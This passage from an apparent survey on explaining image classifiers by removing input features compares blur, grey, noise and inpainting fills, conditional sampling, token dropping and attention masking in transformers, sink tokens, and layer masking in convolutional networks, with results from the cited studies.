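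$$\lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f_c\bigl(\Phi(x; m)\bigr).$$

The first term penalizes each removed pixel and the second is the score that remains, so the best mask removes a small region and sharply lowers the score. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. The preservation game is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed.

A search like this easily finds quirks of the network instead of evidence. In one picture, the mask added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole it should have removed. Flat colours and noise made this more likely than blur did, because they create stronger contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the picture randomly by a few pixels so that the mask couldn't depend on exact alignment.

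For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the resulting mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the model, and ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars.

Blurring a region can leave behind information that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises lemons by their colour. A blurred lemon is still a yellow blob, so the score hardly changes, and the lemon appears unimportant on the map. If blurring a region has no effect, the classifier didn't need the lost detail, but it may still have relied on the information that remained.

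In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 entire photographs as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi had. A ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. Fong and Vedaldi treat the score of the fully blurred image as the floor, so if a photograph scores 0.9 and its blurred copy 0.4, a mask that lowers the score to 0.4 counts as complete suppression.

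Agarwal and Nguyen also covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, following its outline, and tested another network, Inception-v3.

| Fill in place of the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence more effectively than blur or grey. But noise gave the lowest accuracy, probably in part because it also disrupts how the network processes the rest of the picture, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill is good. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between removing the information and keeping the image reasonably close to the training data, and none of the existing fills they tested did both.

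### Sampling a patch from its surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made an early attempt at conditional removal for photographs, averaging the output over what the hidden part could plausibly be. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels inside a square of 14 by 14.
2. Draw ten possible contents for the patch, given the surrounding pixels in the square. The draws come from a multivariate normal distribution, which captures the average value of each pixel and how the pixels vary together.
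3. Run the classifier on the ten resulting images and average the probabilities.
4. Compare this average $p'$ with the original probability $p$ by computing $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2 \frac{p'}{1-p'}$.
5. Move the patch and repeat. Each pixel's attribution is the average over all the patches that contained it.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the result in step 4 is about 3.2.

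This is feasible if we assume that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the picture. The second assumption is doubtful for brain scans, which all show the same anatomy in the same place. When Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to such scans, taking account of location made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

They compared conditional sampling with marginal removal, which takes the replacement patch from the same position in other photographs. Conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object, though the only evidence is example pictures. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal removal gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

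Under conditional sampling, a pixel gets a high score only if the classifier uses it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further. They saw this as an improvement, but it can also remove from the map a feature the classifier relies on, such as the dog's snout in the previous section. Their own model was unlikely to do this, because a normal distribution fitted to small patches can continue a colour or an edge but can't generate a snout.

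The method was also slow. A 224 by 224 image has about 46,000 patch positions, so taking ten samples at each requires about 460,000 runs of the classifier. One explanation took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) described the method as extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed fill.

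### FIDO: searching with an inpainting network

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined Fong and Vedaldi's search with a much stronger generator. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of staying visible, starting at 0.5. At each step it draws several random masks, lets an inpainting network fill the hidden pixels, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the average of

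$$-s_c(\text{visible pixels},\ \text{inpainted rest}) + \lambda \sum_u z_u,$$

where $s_c$ is the log odds of the class and $z_u$ is 1 if pixel $u$ is visible. The final probabilities form the map. This took about one minute per image.

The formula describes the preservation game. Chang and colleagues also tried deletion, but it produced more spurious marks. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a mask can lower the target class's score by accidentally raising the score of any of the 999 other classes. Preservation requires a high score for one particular class, which is hard to produce by accident.

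In one check, they hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when a generative model filled the gaps than when they used the average colour, blur or noise. They then evaluated the maps on 50,000 images with the saliency metric, which crops the picture to a box around the highlighted pixels and enlarges the crop to full size. If the box covers a share $a$ of the picture and the crop gets probability $p$, the metric is

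$$\ln \max(a, 0.05) - \ln p.$$

The metric gives lower, better scores to small boxes that the classifier still recognises. FIDO scored −0.02 with inpainting, 0.77 with blur and 0.84 with the average colour.

On another common test, which compares the maps with boxes that people drew around the objects, inpainting did worse than the other fills. Its error rate was 57.0%, compared with 53.1% for the average colour and 46.9% for guessing a box in the middle of every picture. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps pick out a few informative pixels, including context such as the net around a fish, so they needn't match a box around the whole object. This defence is fair because the boxes show where the object is, not what the classifier uses.

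Agarwal and Nguyen found a more serious problem with the preservation game, in which the inpainter often has to invent a whole scene around a small visible object. When they tried this with 50 photographs of birds, the inpainter, DeepFill, added feathers and beaks to the background. A small piece of bird may therefore score highly partly because the generator has surrounded it with more bird. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred the deletion game because DeepFill produced realistic backgrounds when it had to replace the bird instead. The drawback of deletion is that the search may exploit weaknesses in the classifier.

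### LIME-G

Agarwal and Nguyen put DeepFill into three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME, whose new version they call LIME-G. A photograph of a freight car shows why they thought a better fill would help. The network gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832, which fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. When LIME greyed out parts of the background but left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. It fell much less when DeepFill filled those same parts.

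They also recorded the top labels for 100,000 of LIME's grey-masked images, made from 200 photographs. About 20.5% of the labels went to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. Jain and colleagues later named this skew missingness bias. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

Occlusion improved in a similar way. Over 1,000 images, a grey square placed outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted square changed it by 0.04.

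The explanations also improved modestly. In a deletion test, LIME scored 0.136 and LIME-G 0.117 on ImageNet (lower is better). On Places365, a collection of scenes, the scores were 0.192 and 0.158. The test replaced removed pixels with zeros, as ordinary LIME did in these experiments, so this choice of fill shouldn't have favoured LIME-G. The two methods scored about the same on the saliency metric.

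### LILI

Lindl and colleagues updated this idea with LILI, which uses a more recent inpainter called LaMa. LaMa has 27 million parameters, and its layers use Fourier transforms to combine information from across the whole image, which helps with large gaps. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, can produce better pictures. But LaMa is much faster, which matters because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images per explanation.

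A good inpainter can restore an object that the mask was meant to remove if part of the object remains visible. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but missed thin slivers at their edges, and LaMa used these slivers to paint the rose hips back in. Lindl and colleagues therefore trace the border of each superpixel and widen the mask by a chosen number of pixels on all sides. LaMa filled the area with background once the slivers were hidden. In other examples, the classifier stayed confident when the masks were not widened, but its confidence dropped sharply when they were widened by 8 pixels.

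They compared LIME, LIME-G and LILI on explanations of the Inception V3 network. The first column below is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features they produce deep inside a network. If the features have means $\mu$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_g$, it equals

$$\lVert \mu - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

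The comparison used 10,000 photographs and five altered versions of each. The other columns come from 100 images.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | Best average saliency metric (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, superpixel's average colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
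| LILI | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

LILI's images were by far the closest to real photographs, while DeepFill's were further away than LIME's patches of average colour. Inpainting therefore doesn't guarantee realistic inputs. A low FID also doesn't show that the content was removed, because an inpainter that restored every rose hip perfectly would score close to zero.

The saliency metric is better evidence about the explanations. LILI's advantage of 0.19 over LIME is equivalent to a box about 17% smaller with the same probability. LILI scored −1.766 without any widening, so most of the gain came from LaMa. Widening by 3 pixels gave the best result, and wider margins did worse than none. The advantage is small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of LILI's scores spanned more than one point. LIME-G and LILI also each had four attempts, with different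 margins, while LIME had one.

Widening the mask also hides pixels from neighbouring superpixels, so some of the effect of hiding one superpixel may come from its neighbours. A superpixel of 30 by 30 pixels covers 900 pixels, but with a margin of 8 pixels on each side, its mask covers 2,116.

The agreement column shows how similarly ten runs ranked the ten most important superpixels. LILI was slightly less consistent than LIME. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because LaMa fills a gap differently depending on which other superpixels are hidden, whereas LIME always fills a given superpixel with the same colour. The overlapping masks may add to the effect.

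Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite in their tests, where LIME-G was more consistent than LIME. The different fills probably explain much of the disagreement. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME painted superpixels grey, which often pushed the score close to zero no matter which ones were hidden, so the rankings were largely noise. Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its average colour, which leaves more of the picture recognisable. They also used 1,000 samples per explanation, twice as many as Agarwal and Nguyen.

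Lindl and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one classifier, one quality metric and LIME's default settings.

### When the generator puts the object back

The rose hips are an example of a general problem. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) reports that a shadow outside the mask, or the shape of the mask itself, can lead a generator to recreate the removed object. Shadows often remain because, according to *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025), inpainters given only the object's mask struggle to remove its shadows and reflections. If the object comes back, the score stays high and the map wrongly suggests that the classifier didn't need the object.

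When a generator redraws the removed feature, whether that is a mistake depends on what it inferred the feature from. If it restores a rose hip from a sliver that the mask missed, the mask was too small, and widening it helps. If it draws a snout because the rest of the dog is visible, it is doing what exact conditional removal requires, so neither a wider mask nor a better generator will help much.

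*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generated fills resemble the original content too closely and can hide features that matter. It proposes filling the gaps with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that relate to one another and to the visible pixels as the originals do, but otherwise resemble the originals as little as possible.

Another solution is to have people check the edited pictures. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from photographs. Two people checked each result. If either said the object was still there, the researchers reviewed the picture and discarded it if the removal had failed. This worked for 1,306 edited pictures, but checking 1,000 images for every LIME explanation would be impractical.

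### When the fill adds evidence of its own

A generator can also paint something new that affects the prediction. *OmniPaint* (2025) includes a measure that detects such additions in object removal. A segmentation program identifies objects that lie entirely inside the filled area, and the measure penalises those that don't match their surroundings.

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues examined a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with ice or water in 44 pictures where the program had detected them. The program then found no seals in 36 of those pictures.

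They conclude that the detector relies on the fine details of a seal's shape. The result suggests that ice and water alone rarely trigger a detection, but removing the whole animal can't show which of its features matter. For the other eight pictures, the count alone doesn't show whether the detector responded to the background or to something seal-like that the generator left behind.

Replacing the seals with boats was harder. Only 20 of 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those. It sometimes gave opposite results for boats that looked alike. The detector may confuse boats with seals, or it may have reacted to oddities in the generated boats. Testing the detector on photographs of real boats would help settle this.

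In *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026) study visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, and look for the regions on which an answer depends. They reject blur because it can preserve a region's meaning, and flat colour because it can introduce a new one. Instead, they use Stable Diffusion 2 to repaint one region at a time, then check with two models whether the correct answer has become less likely. When they used these regions to teach a model where to look, its accuracy on a set of difficult questions rose from 82.3% to 85.8%.

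For each region, a model lists things that should or shouldn't appear there to make the correct answer false, and the generator follows that list. The method therefore finds regions where a change could alter the answer. These regions are useful for training, but they don't simply show what happens when content is absent. In counting questions, for example, the method sometimes marks empty background because the generator can add objects there.

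Averaging over several different fills would reduce the influence of any object that one fill adds by accident. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged over ten samples per patch, whereas LIME-G and LILI use one fill per mask. These two methods average over many masks, but that won't cancel the effect if the generator tends to add the same thing each time.

### The generator's own training

An inpainter's output depends on the images it was trained on. LaMa, for example, was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so it may fill a gap in a medical scan badly. An explanation that relies on the filled image therefore reflects both the classifier and the inpainter.

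One way to test whether the result depends on the generator is to repeat the analysis with a different one. Wen and colleagues did this when they compared people with 19 models that describe pictures. They treated an object as important if removing it changed the description a lot. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. The models were also more sensitive than people to an object's size.

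The researchers then removed the same objects with MAT, an older inpainter that works differently from Nano Banana 2. The gap between people and models remained, as did the difference in sensitivity to size. They also checked whether Nano Banana 2 had altered anything outside the masks. Such changes were only weakly related to the size of the removed object, and people and models reacted to them similarly, so these changes don't explain the result.

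This is a good reply to the objection, but it applies to an average over 1,306 edited pictures, and an individual map could still change with the generator. People and models also saw the same edited pictures, so many faults in the fills would have affected both, whereas an explanation of a single classifier has no such comparison to control for them.

### The cost in time

LILI takes 12 seconds, almost three times as long as LIME but far less than the 20 to 70 minutes that Zintgraf and colleagues needed. Diffusion models are still slow for methods that need many samples. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days for Stable Diffusion to generate 50,000 images on one A100 graphics processor, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that rate, the 1,000 images for one LIME explanation would take 2.4 hours. Aghakishiyeva's group expects faster models to shorten this considerably, but for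 now recommends inpainting for validating a model and investigating its failures, not for routine use.

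## Making the network skip the masked region

A researcher can keep the trained weights and make the network skip the hidden region instead of filling the gap. In a transformer, this means dropping the tokens of the hidden patches or blocking attention to them. In a convolutional network, it means using layer masking, a method by Balasubramanian and Feizi.

### How a transformer leaves out a patch

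An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$, which gives a score $s_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose an image has only three patches, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and a researcher wants to remove the first.

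| | First patch | Second patch | Third patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| First token dropped | – | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| First patch black, with a score of 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The black patch still gets 0.21 of the attention, so about a fifth of the update comes from the black patch. A lower score would reduce this share but not to zero. At a score of −2, the patch would still get 0.035. Replacing the token with a vector of zeros doesn't solve the problem either. Ignoring bias terms, its score and value are both zero, so it gets 0.21 of the attention but contributes nothing, which shrinks the update by about a fifth.

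Token dropping avoids this by deleting the token, which Jain and colleagues do before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so a patch from the top right corner still counts as top right.

Attention masking keeps the token in the list but stops the network from attending to it. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) set the score of each hidden token to −∞ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the token's weight is exactly zero and the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, as if it had been dropped. They apply this mask in every layer and in every head, which is one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer.

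The two methods give the same output, apart from rounding, under four conditions:

- the masking starts at the first layer
- it covers every layer and head
- the visible tokens keep the same positions
- the final step also ignores the hidden tokens

They are equivalent because attention is the only step in a standard transformer layer that passes information between tokens. A masked token still goes through its own updates, but nothing else uses the results. The last condition matters for models that average all their tokens before choosing a class, because including the masked tokens in that average would let their content affect the prediction.

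Dropping tokens takes less computation than masking them, since an attention layer compares 9,604 pairs for 98 tokens and 38,416 for 196. Masking makes it easier to process several images together because the lists of tokens stay the same length. Jain and colleagues combine the two by dropping tokens, padding the shorter lists with dummy tokens and masking the dummies.

Dropping the masked tokens leaves no fill whose colour could affect the result. The shape of the mask could still matter, because the positions of the visible tokens show where the gaps are, and a network trained with gaps that depend on the class could learn to use them. Balasubramanian and Feizi's claim that token dropping makes a transformer completely insensitive to mask shape is therefore slightly too strong. An image with missing tokens may also differ from what the network saw in training, although the transformer that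 Jain and colleagues retrained with half its tokens missing behaved much like the original.

The main practical limit is that each token represents a whole patch, so Jain and colleagues drop the entire token even if the region covers only part of the patch. For example, a square of 16 by 16 pixels that straddles the corner where four patches meet covers 256 pixels, but removing it takes out all four patches, or 1,024 pixels. Removing a small object or an irregular superpixel therefore also removes some of its surroundings. A token must also be either kept or dropped, so this method doesn't work with Fong and Vedaldi's search, which adjusts a mask gradually between 0 and 1. Jain and colleagues could run that search only on ResNet-50, with black patches.

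### Maps made by removing tokens

In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues base an explanation method on token dropping. They run the transformer on 1,024 different subsets of 98 tokens, half the usual number, and record the class probability each time. A patch's attribution is the average probability over the subsets that contain it. A patch that appears in three subsets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.6.

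The method groups the network's internal activations into 1,024 patterns and keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values in each. Choosing subsets this way gives more focused masks than choosing them at random, but the gaps may then follow the outlines of objects. The method did better than existing ones on several common measures in the researchers' tests on two transformers. Some of those measures replace pixels with a fill, so the evaluation reintroduced the problem that the method avoids.

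*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses a simpler procedure to find predictions that depend on something other than the object. It removes one token at a time from a 196-token image and records how much the probability of the correct class drops. It then divides the largest drop outside the box around the object by the largest drop inside it. For example, if the largest drop outside the box is 0.12, from a patch with a watermark, and the largest drop inside is 0.04, the ratio is 3.

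High ratios helped identify images where a watermark mattered more than the object and, in a case study on mammograms, predictions that relied on areas outside the breast. The ratio also varied with how a model was trained. On 26,317 images that three models with the same architecture all classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labelled images, 0.68 for one that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and 0.35 for one that first learned through DINO, another method that doesn't use labels.

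A high ratio doesn't always mean the model has learned a bad shortcut. The classes with the highest ratios include ping-pong balls and pucks, which may occupy a single patch, leaving the model little to use except the context. Some boxes are also wrong or incomplete. According to the paper, nobody has checked the ratio against a set of known spurious features.

Removing one token at a time also misses anything that appears in several places, as occlusion does when an image contains two dogs. In the model trained on labels, removing the most influential token lowered the probability by only 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. A transformer can often still classify an image when scattered patches are missing, which suits it to token dropping but leaves only small differences to measure.

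### Removing the whole picture from a question

It is usually impossible to check a removal method against $F^*$, the score with the content truly absent, unless the model can also answer questions without a picture. The comparison by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-4B, mentioned earlier, tested six removal methods on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture.

The distances in the table are Kullback–Leibler divergences. They measure how far the model's answers, after every image token is removed, are from its answers to the question alone. The last column comes from a second test, described below.

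| Removal method | Distance from the text-only answer | Rank correlation with attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | – |
| Average image token from the dataset | 1.38 | 0.947 |
| The model's padding token | 1.45 | 0.986 |
| Tokens of a black picture | 2.72 | 0.986 |
| Tokens of a blurred picture | 3.14 | 0.982 |
| Tokens of a grey picture | 3.27 | 0.971 |

For scale, suppose the model would say "yes" with probability 0.5 without a picture. A distance of 0.37 would mean this probability had moved to about 0.14 or 0.86, and a distance of 2.72 would mean it had moved to about 0.001 or 0.999.

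This makes sense because a black picture is still evidence about what the picture contains. If someone asks whether there is a dog in it, the right answer is no, while someone who has seen no picture can only guess. A black picture therefore can't stand in for having no picture. Attention masking came much closer to the text-only answer. The remaining difference of 0.37 may come from the fixed markers around the image, which stayed in the input, or from the positions of the words after it.

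In the second test, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues examined the score they had designed the method for. This score uses Shapley values to estimate how much the answer depended on the wording of the question rather than on the picture. They computed it for each of the 100 questions with all six removal methods and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings were nearly the same, each correlating with the attention-masking ranking at 0.947 or higher. Under every method, wrong answers scored 0.49 to 0.59 higher than right ones.

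So a black picture can still rank questions well, even if it is a poor substitute for removing the picture. If it shifts the score by a similar amount for every question, the order doesn't change. But the scores themselves did change, and for wrong answers the average changed sign, which changes the conclusion one would draw. It was +0.18 with attention masking, which points to reliance on the wording, but −0.15 with black.

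These correlations don't show that the choice is harmless for attribution maps. The score averages over all the regions of a picture, so two methods can agree on the average but disagree about which region mattered. The black, grey and blurred versions also all used attention masking to remove words from the question, which guaranteed some of the agreement.

When only part of the picture is hidden, attention masking in these models can leave some information about that part behind. An image encoder first turns the picture into tokens, and a language model then uses them to produce an answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues mask the tokens in the language model, after the encoder has already passed information between patches. The token for a dog's ear may therefore contain information about the snout, which hiding the snout's token won't remove, but masking from the encoder's first layer would.

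### Tokens that hold information about the whole picture

The mixing of information causes a further problem, which *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) examines in eight vision transformers. As an image passes through a transformer, a few tokens can become "sinks", which have much larger values than the rest and hold information about the whole picture. Many transformers have extra tokens that don't represent any patch, such as one used for the final classification, and these can act as sinks. SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, has no such tokens, and its sinks form on ordinary patches, often in the background and in different places from image to image. A researcher who drops patches may therefore delete the sinks by accident.

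To measure the effect, Wyatt and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the 441 patch tokens, in one or a few square blocks, and ran the rest of the network on those. They did this 1,000 times per image. A patch's impact is the average probability of the predicted class when the patch is kept, minus the average when it is removed. LIME makes the same comparison when all its samples have equal weight.

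Most of the transformers had 12 layers, called blocks and numbered from 0. The researchers also varied where they removed tokens, using the start of block 0, 3, 6 or 9. Removal at block 0 is ordinary token dropping. Removal at block 6 takes less computation because the first six blocks run only once per image, and 1,000 samples then require about as much computation as 47 complete runs.

Two measures summarise the results. Stability is the share of samples whose predicted class stayed the same. Off-box mass is the share of positive impact that fell outside the box around the object, divided by the share of the picture outside the box. If the area outside the box takes up 60% of a picture and receives 18% of the positive impact, the off-box mass is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. Impact spread evenly over the picture would give a value of 1.

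| Removal at block 6 | Stability | Off-box mass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 49.4% | 0.30 |
| DINOv3, extra tokens also removed | 3.9% | 0.41 |
| SigLIP 2 | 8.7% | 0.95 |
| SigLIP 2, five tokens with the largest values kept | 36.6% | 0.36 |
| SigLIP 2, five random tokens kept | 11.7% | 1.02 |

DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, kept its prediction in about half the samples despite losing nine tenths of the patches. Removing its extra tokens as well made its predictions collapse. At block 3, removing these tokens also spread the impact over the background, raising off-box mass from 0.30 to 0.82. At block 6, the map stayed mostly on the object, probably because the patches had already picked up information from the extra tokens.

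The opposite intervention, always keeping the five patch tokens with the largest values, helped SigLIP 2. It cut the model's off-box mass from 0.95 to 0.36 and made its predictions four times as stable. Keeping five random tokens made little difference, so the improvement didn't come from having a few more patches. The researchers also tried moving the large values into a new token that they always kept, which helped almost as much. Adding the same token without moving the values didn't help.

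SigLIP 2 was the only one of the eight models without extra tokens, so the evidence about such models comes from one case. But the interventions on both models point to the same cause. Training on captions doesn't seem to be the explanation, since another model trained on pictures and text behaved normally.

Protecting sinks doesn't fix ordinary token dropping, because at block 0 no patch has gathered information about the whole picture yet and there is nothing to protect. Stability at that block was 48.7% for DINOv3 but 0.9% for SigLIP 2. Keeping SigLIP 2's five largest tokens raised its stability only to 2.7% and didn't change off-box mass. Dropping tokens at the input can therefore work well in one transformer and fail almost completely in another, which is worth checking first when explaining a model that uses SigLIP 2.

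Keeping sinks at later blocks has a drawback that these measures don't capture. If a sink holds information about the whole picture, that may include information about the patches the researcher removed. The result then shows what happens when the network loses those tokens midway, and the content of the patches may still affect the prediction. This may not matter much for most models. In the seven models other than SigLIP 2, maps from the first and last points of removal had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86, although Wyatt and colleagues call these best-case figures because they used the same random samples at every point.

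### Layer masking in a convolutional network

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop, and near the edge of a mask its filter windows contain both visible and hidden cells. Balasubramanian and Feizi keep the results from these mixed windows, because discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer and could soon eliminate it. They try to make the hidden cells in those windows as inconspicuous as possible.

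The network receives the image $x$ and a mask $m$, in which 1 means visible and 0 hidden. (This is the reverse of $M$, the set of removed pixels.) A layer $g$ with a window of $k$ by $k$ cells becomes

$$g_{\text{masked}}(x, m) = \bigl(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr).$$

The first part is the layer's ordinary calculation on a padded input, and the second is the mask for the next layer.

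**Neighbour padding.** The method sets all hidden cells to zero, so that their content is gone. It then fills every hidden cell that touches a visible one, including diagonally, with the average of the visible cells around it. Here is one pass on a small grid whose two right-hand columns are hidden:

| Before | | | | | After one pass | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
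| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The top cell of the third column touches 4 and 6, so it becomes 5. The middle cell touches 4, 6 and 8, so it becomes 6, and the bottom cell touches 6 and 8, so it becomes 7. The fourth column touches no visible cells yet. The filled cells then count as visible, and the next pass gives the fourth column 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The method makes $k$ passes, enough to cover the windows that overlap the edge.

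Padding helps, for example, with a filter that subtracts each cell from its right-hand neighbour. At the edge of the mask, zeros would make this filter output −4, −6 and −8, as if the picture had a strong line there. After padding, it outputs 1, 0 and −1.

Each layer passes the next one an updated mask that marks which outputs depend on something visible. Max-pooling the old mask takes the largest value in each window, so an output gets a 1 if its window contained at least one visible cell and a 0 otherwise. With a window of three cells, the mask row 1 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 1 1 1 0 0 0. The next layer sets the outputs marked 0 to zero before it starts its own padding.

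A hole therefore loses one cell on every side at each layer with a window three cells wide. In networks such as ResNet-50, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output limit this shrinking. When layer masking adds the two, it treats a cell as visible only if visible in both, which usually restores the hole to its size at the start of the block.

Steps that treat every cell separately, such as setting negative values to zero, leave the mask as it is.

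Near the end, the network averages each feature over the whole grid. Hidden cells contain zeros, which lower this average, so the method divides the result by the share of visible cells. On a 7 by 7 grid with 30 visible cells that all have the value 2, the ordinary average is 60/49, or about 1.22. Dividing by 30/49 restores it to 2. The last layers then run as usual. If the whole picture is hidden, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so explanation methods that require a score for a fully hidden image, such as those based on Shapley values, must get that score another way.

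Layer masking still uses a fill, which is the padding it recomputes at every layer. But this padding depends only on what is visible, nobody has to choose a colour for it, and the method discards most of it after each step.

### How well layer masking works

In Balasubramanian and Feizi's comparison, described earlier, ResNet-50's average accuracy with random patches removed was 0.577 with layer masking, 0.240 with grey and 0.181 with black. With half the patches removed, layer masking kept accuracy above 70%. The extra accuracy must come from better use of the visible patches rather than from leaked information about the hidden ones, because none of these methods lets the hidden content reach the network, and the outlines of random patches are uninformative.

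The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered, averaging accuracy over different ways of dividing and masking the pictures. The full method scored 0.560. Replacing neighbour padding with zeros lowered this to 0.450, barely better than the 0.440 for grey, so most of the benefit depends on smoothing the edge. Applying the mask in only about the first half of the layers gave 0.510.

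Partial convolution, an older inpainting technique, gives more weight to the edge of the masked region. It makes up for hidden cells by scaling up the result, so if three of a window's nine cells are visible, the result is multiplied by three. This can work in a network trained for it, but in an unmodified ResNet-50 it strengthens the false lines at the edge. Average accuracy with random patches was 0.192, about the same as with black masks.

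LIME's explanations also improved. The researchers explained ResNet-50's predictions on 512 images, using 500 samples for each explanation. The results for square patches were as follows.

| Removal method used by LIME | Accuracy after removing the top 20 patches (lower is better) | Alignment with the object (higher is better) | Overlap of the top 20 with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
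| Black | 0.701 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Grey | 0.609 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.186 |

Alignment ranges from −1 to 1, and random scores would average 0. LIME with black patches scored barely above 0. In a picture of a dog and a cat, LIME with black or grey patches marked parts of the cat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog", while LIME with layer masking mostly picked out the dog.

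Unlike the first column, the alignment and overlap columns assume that the network used the object. But the first column does depend on a fill, because the researchers painted the top patches grey to remove them. That should have favoured the explanations made with grey, so layer masking's large lead is convincing. The lead was smaller with superpixels, at 0.229 against 0.348 for one common way of drawing them.

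Layer masking may also suit LIME, which fits a linear formula, because it makes the network's response more nearly linear. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by computing the network's internal features with only one patch visible at a time, adding them up, and comparing the sum with the features of the complete picture. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the similarity was 0.65 with layer masking, 0.44 with grey and 0.38 with black, where 1 is a perfect match. For a vision transformer with token dropping, it was only 0.09, because attention combines information from distant patches from the first layer on. LIME usually leaves about half the picture visible, which is a much easier case, but the low figure still suggests that removing patches without a fill doesn't make LIME's linear formula a good description of a transformer.

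### What layer masking leaves unsolved

Layer masking needs access to every layer of the network, and someone has to write a masked version of each type of layer. It therefore doesn't work on a model that a company offers as an online service, and token dropping works there only if the service supports it. The original version of LIME works on such a model because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

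The weights stay the same, but the network runs on padded edges and rescaled averages that it wasn't trained on, which could still distort its outputs. Judging by the accuracy figures, this distortion appears much smaller than with black or grey masks. The change in results when a mask was cut into pieces and the pieces were moved also suggests that the network relied less on the mask's outline.

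Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT, a type of vision transformer, was more robust to missing patches than ResNet-50, even when ResNet-50 used layer masking. DeiT's training included altered images, which also makes transformers more robust, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

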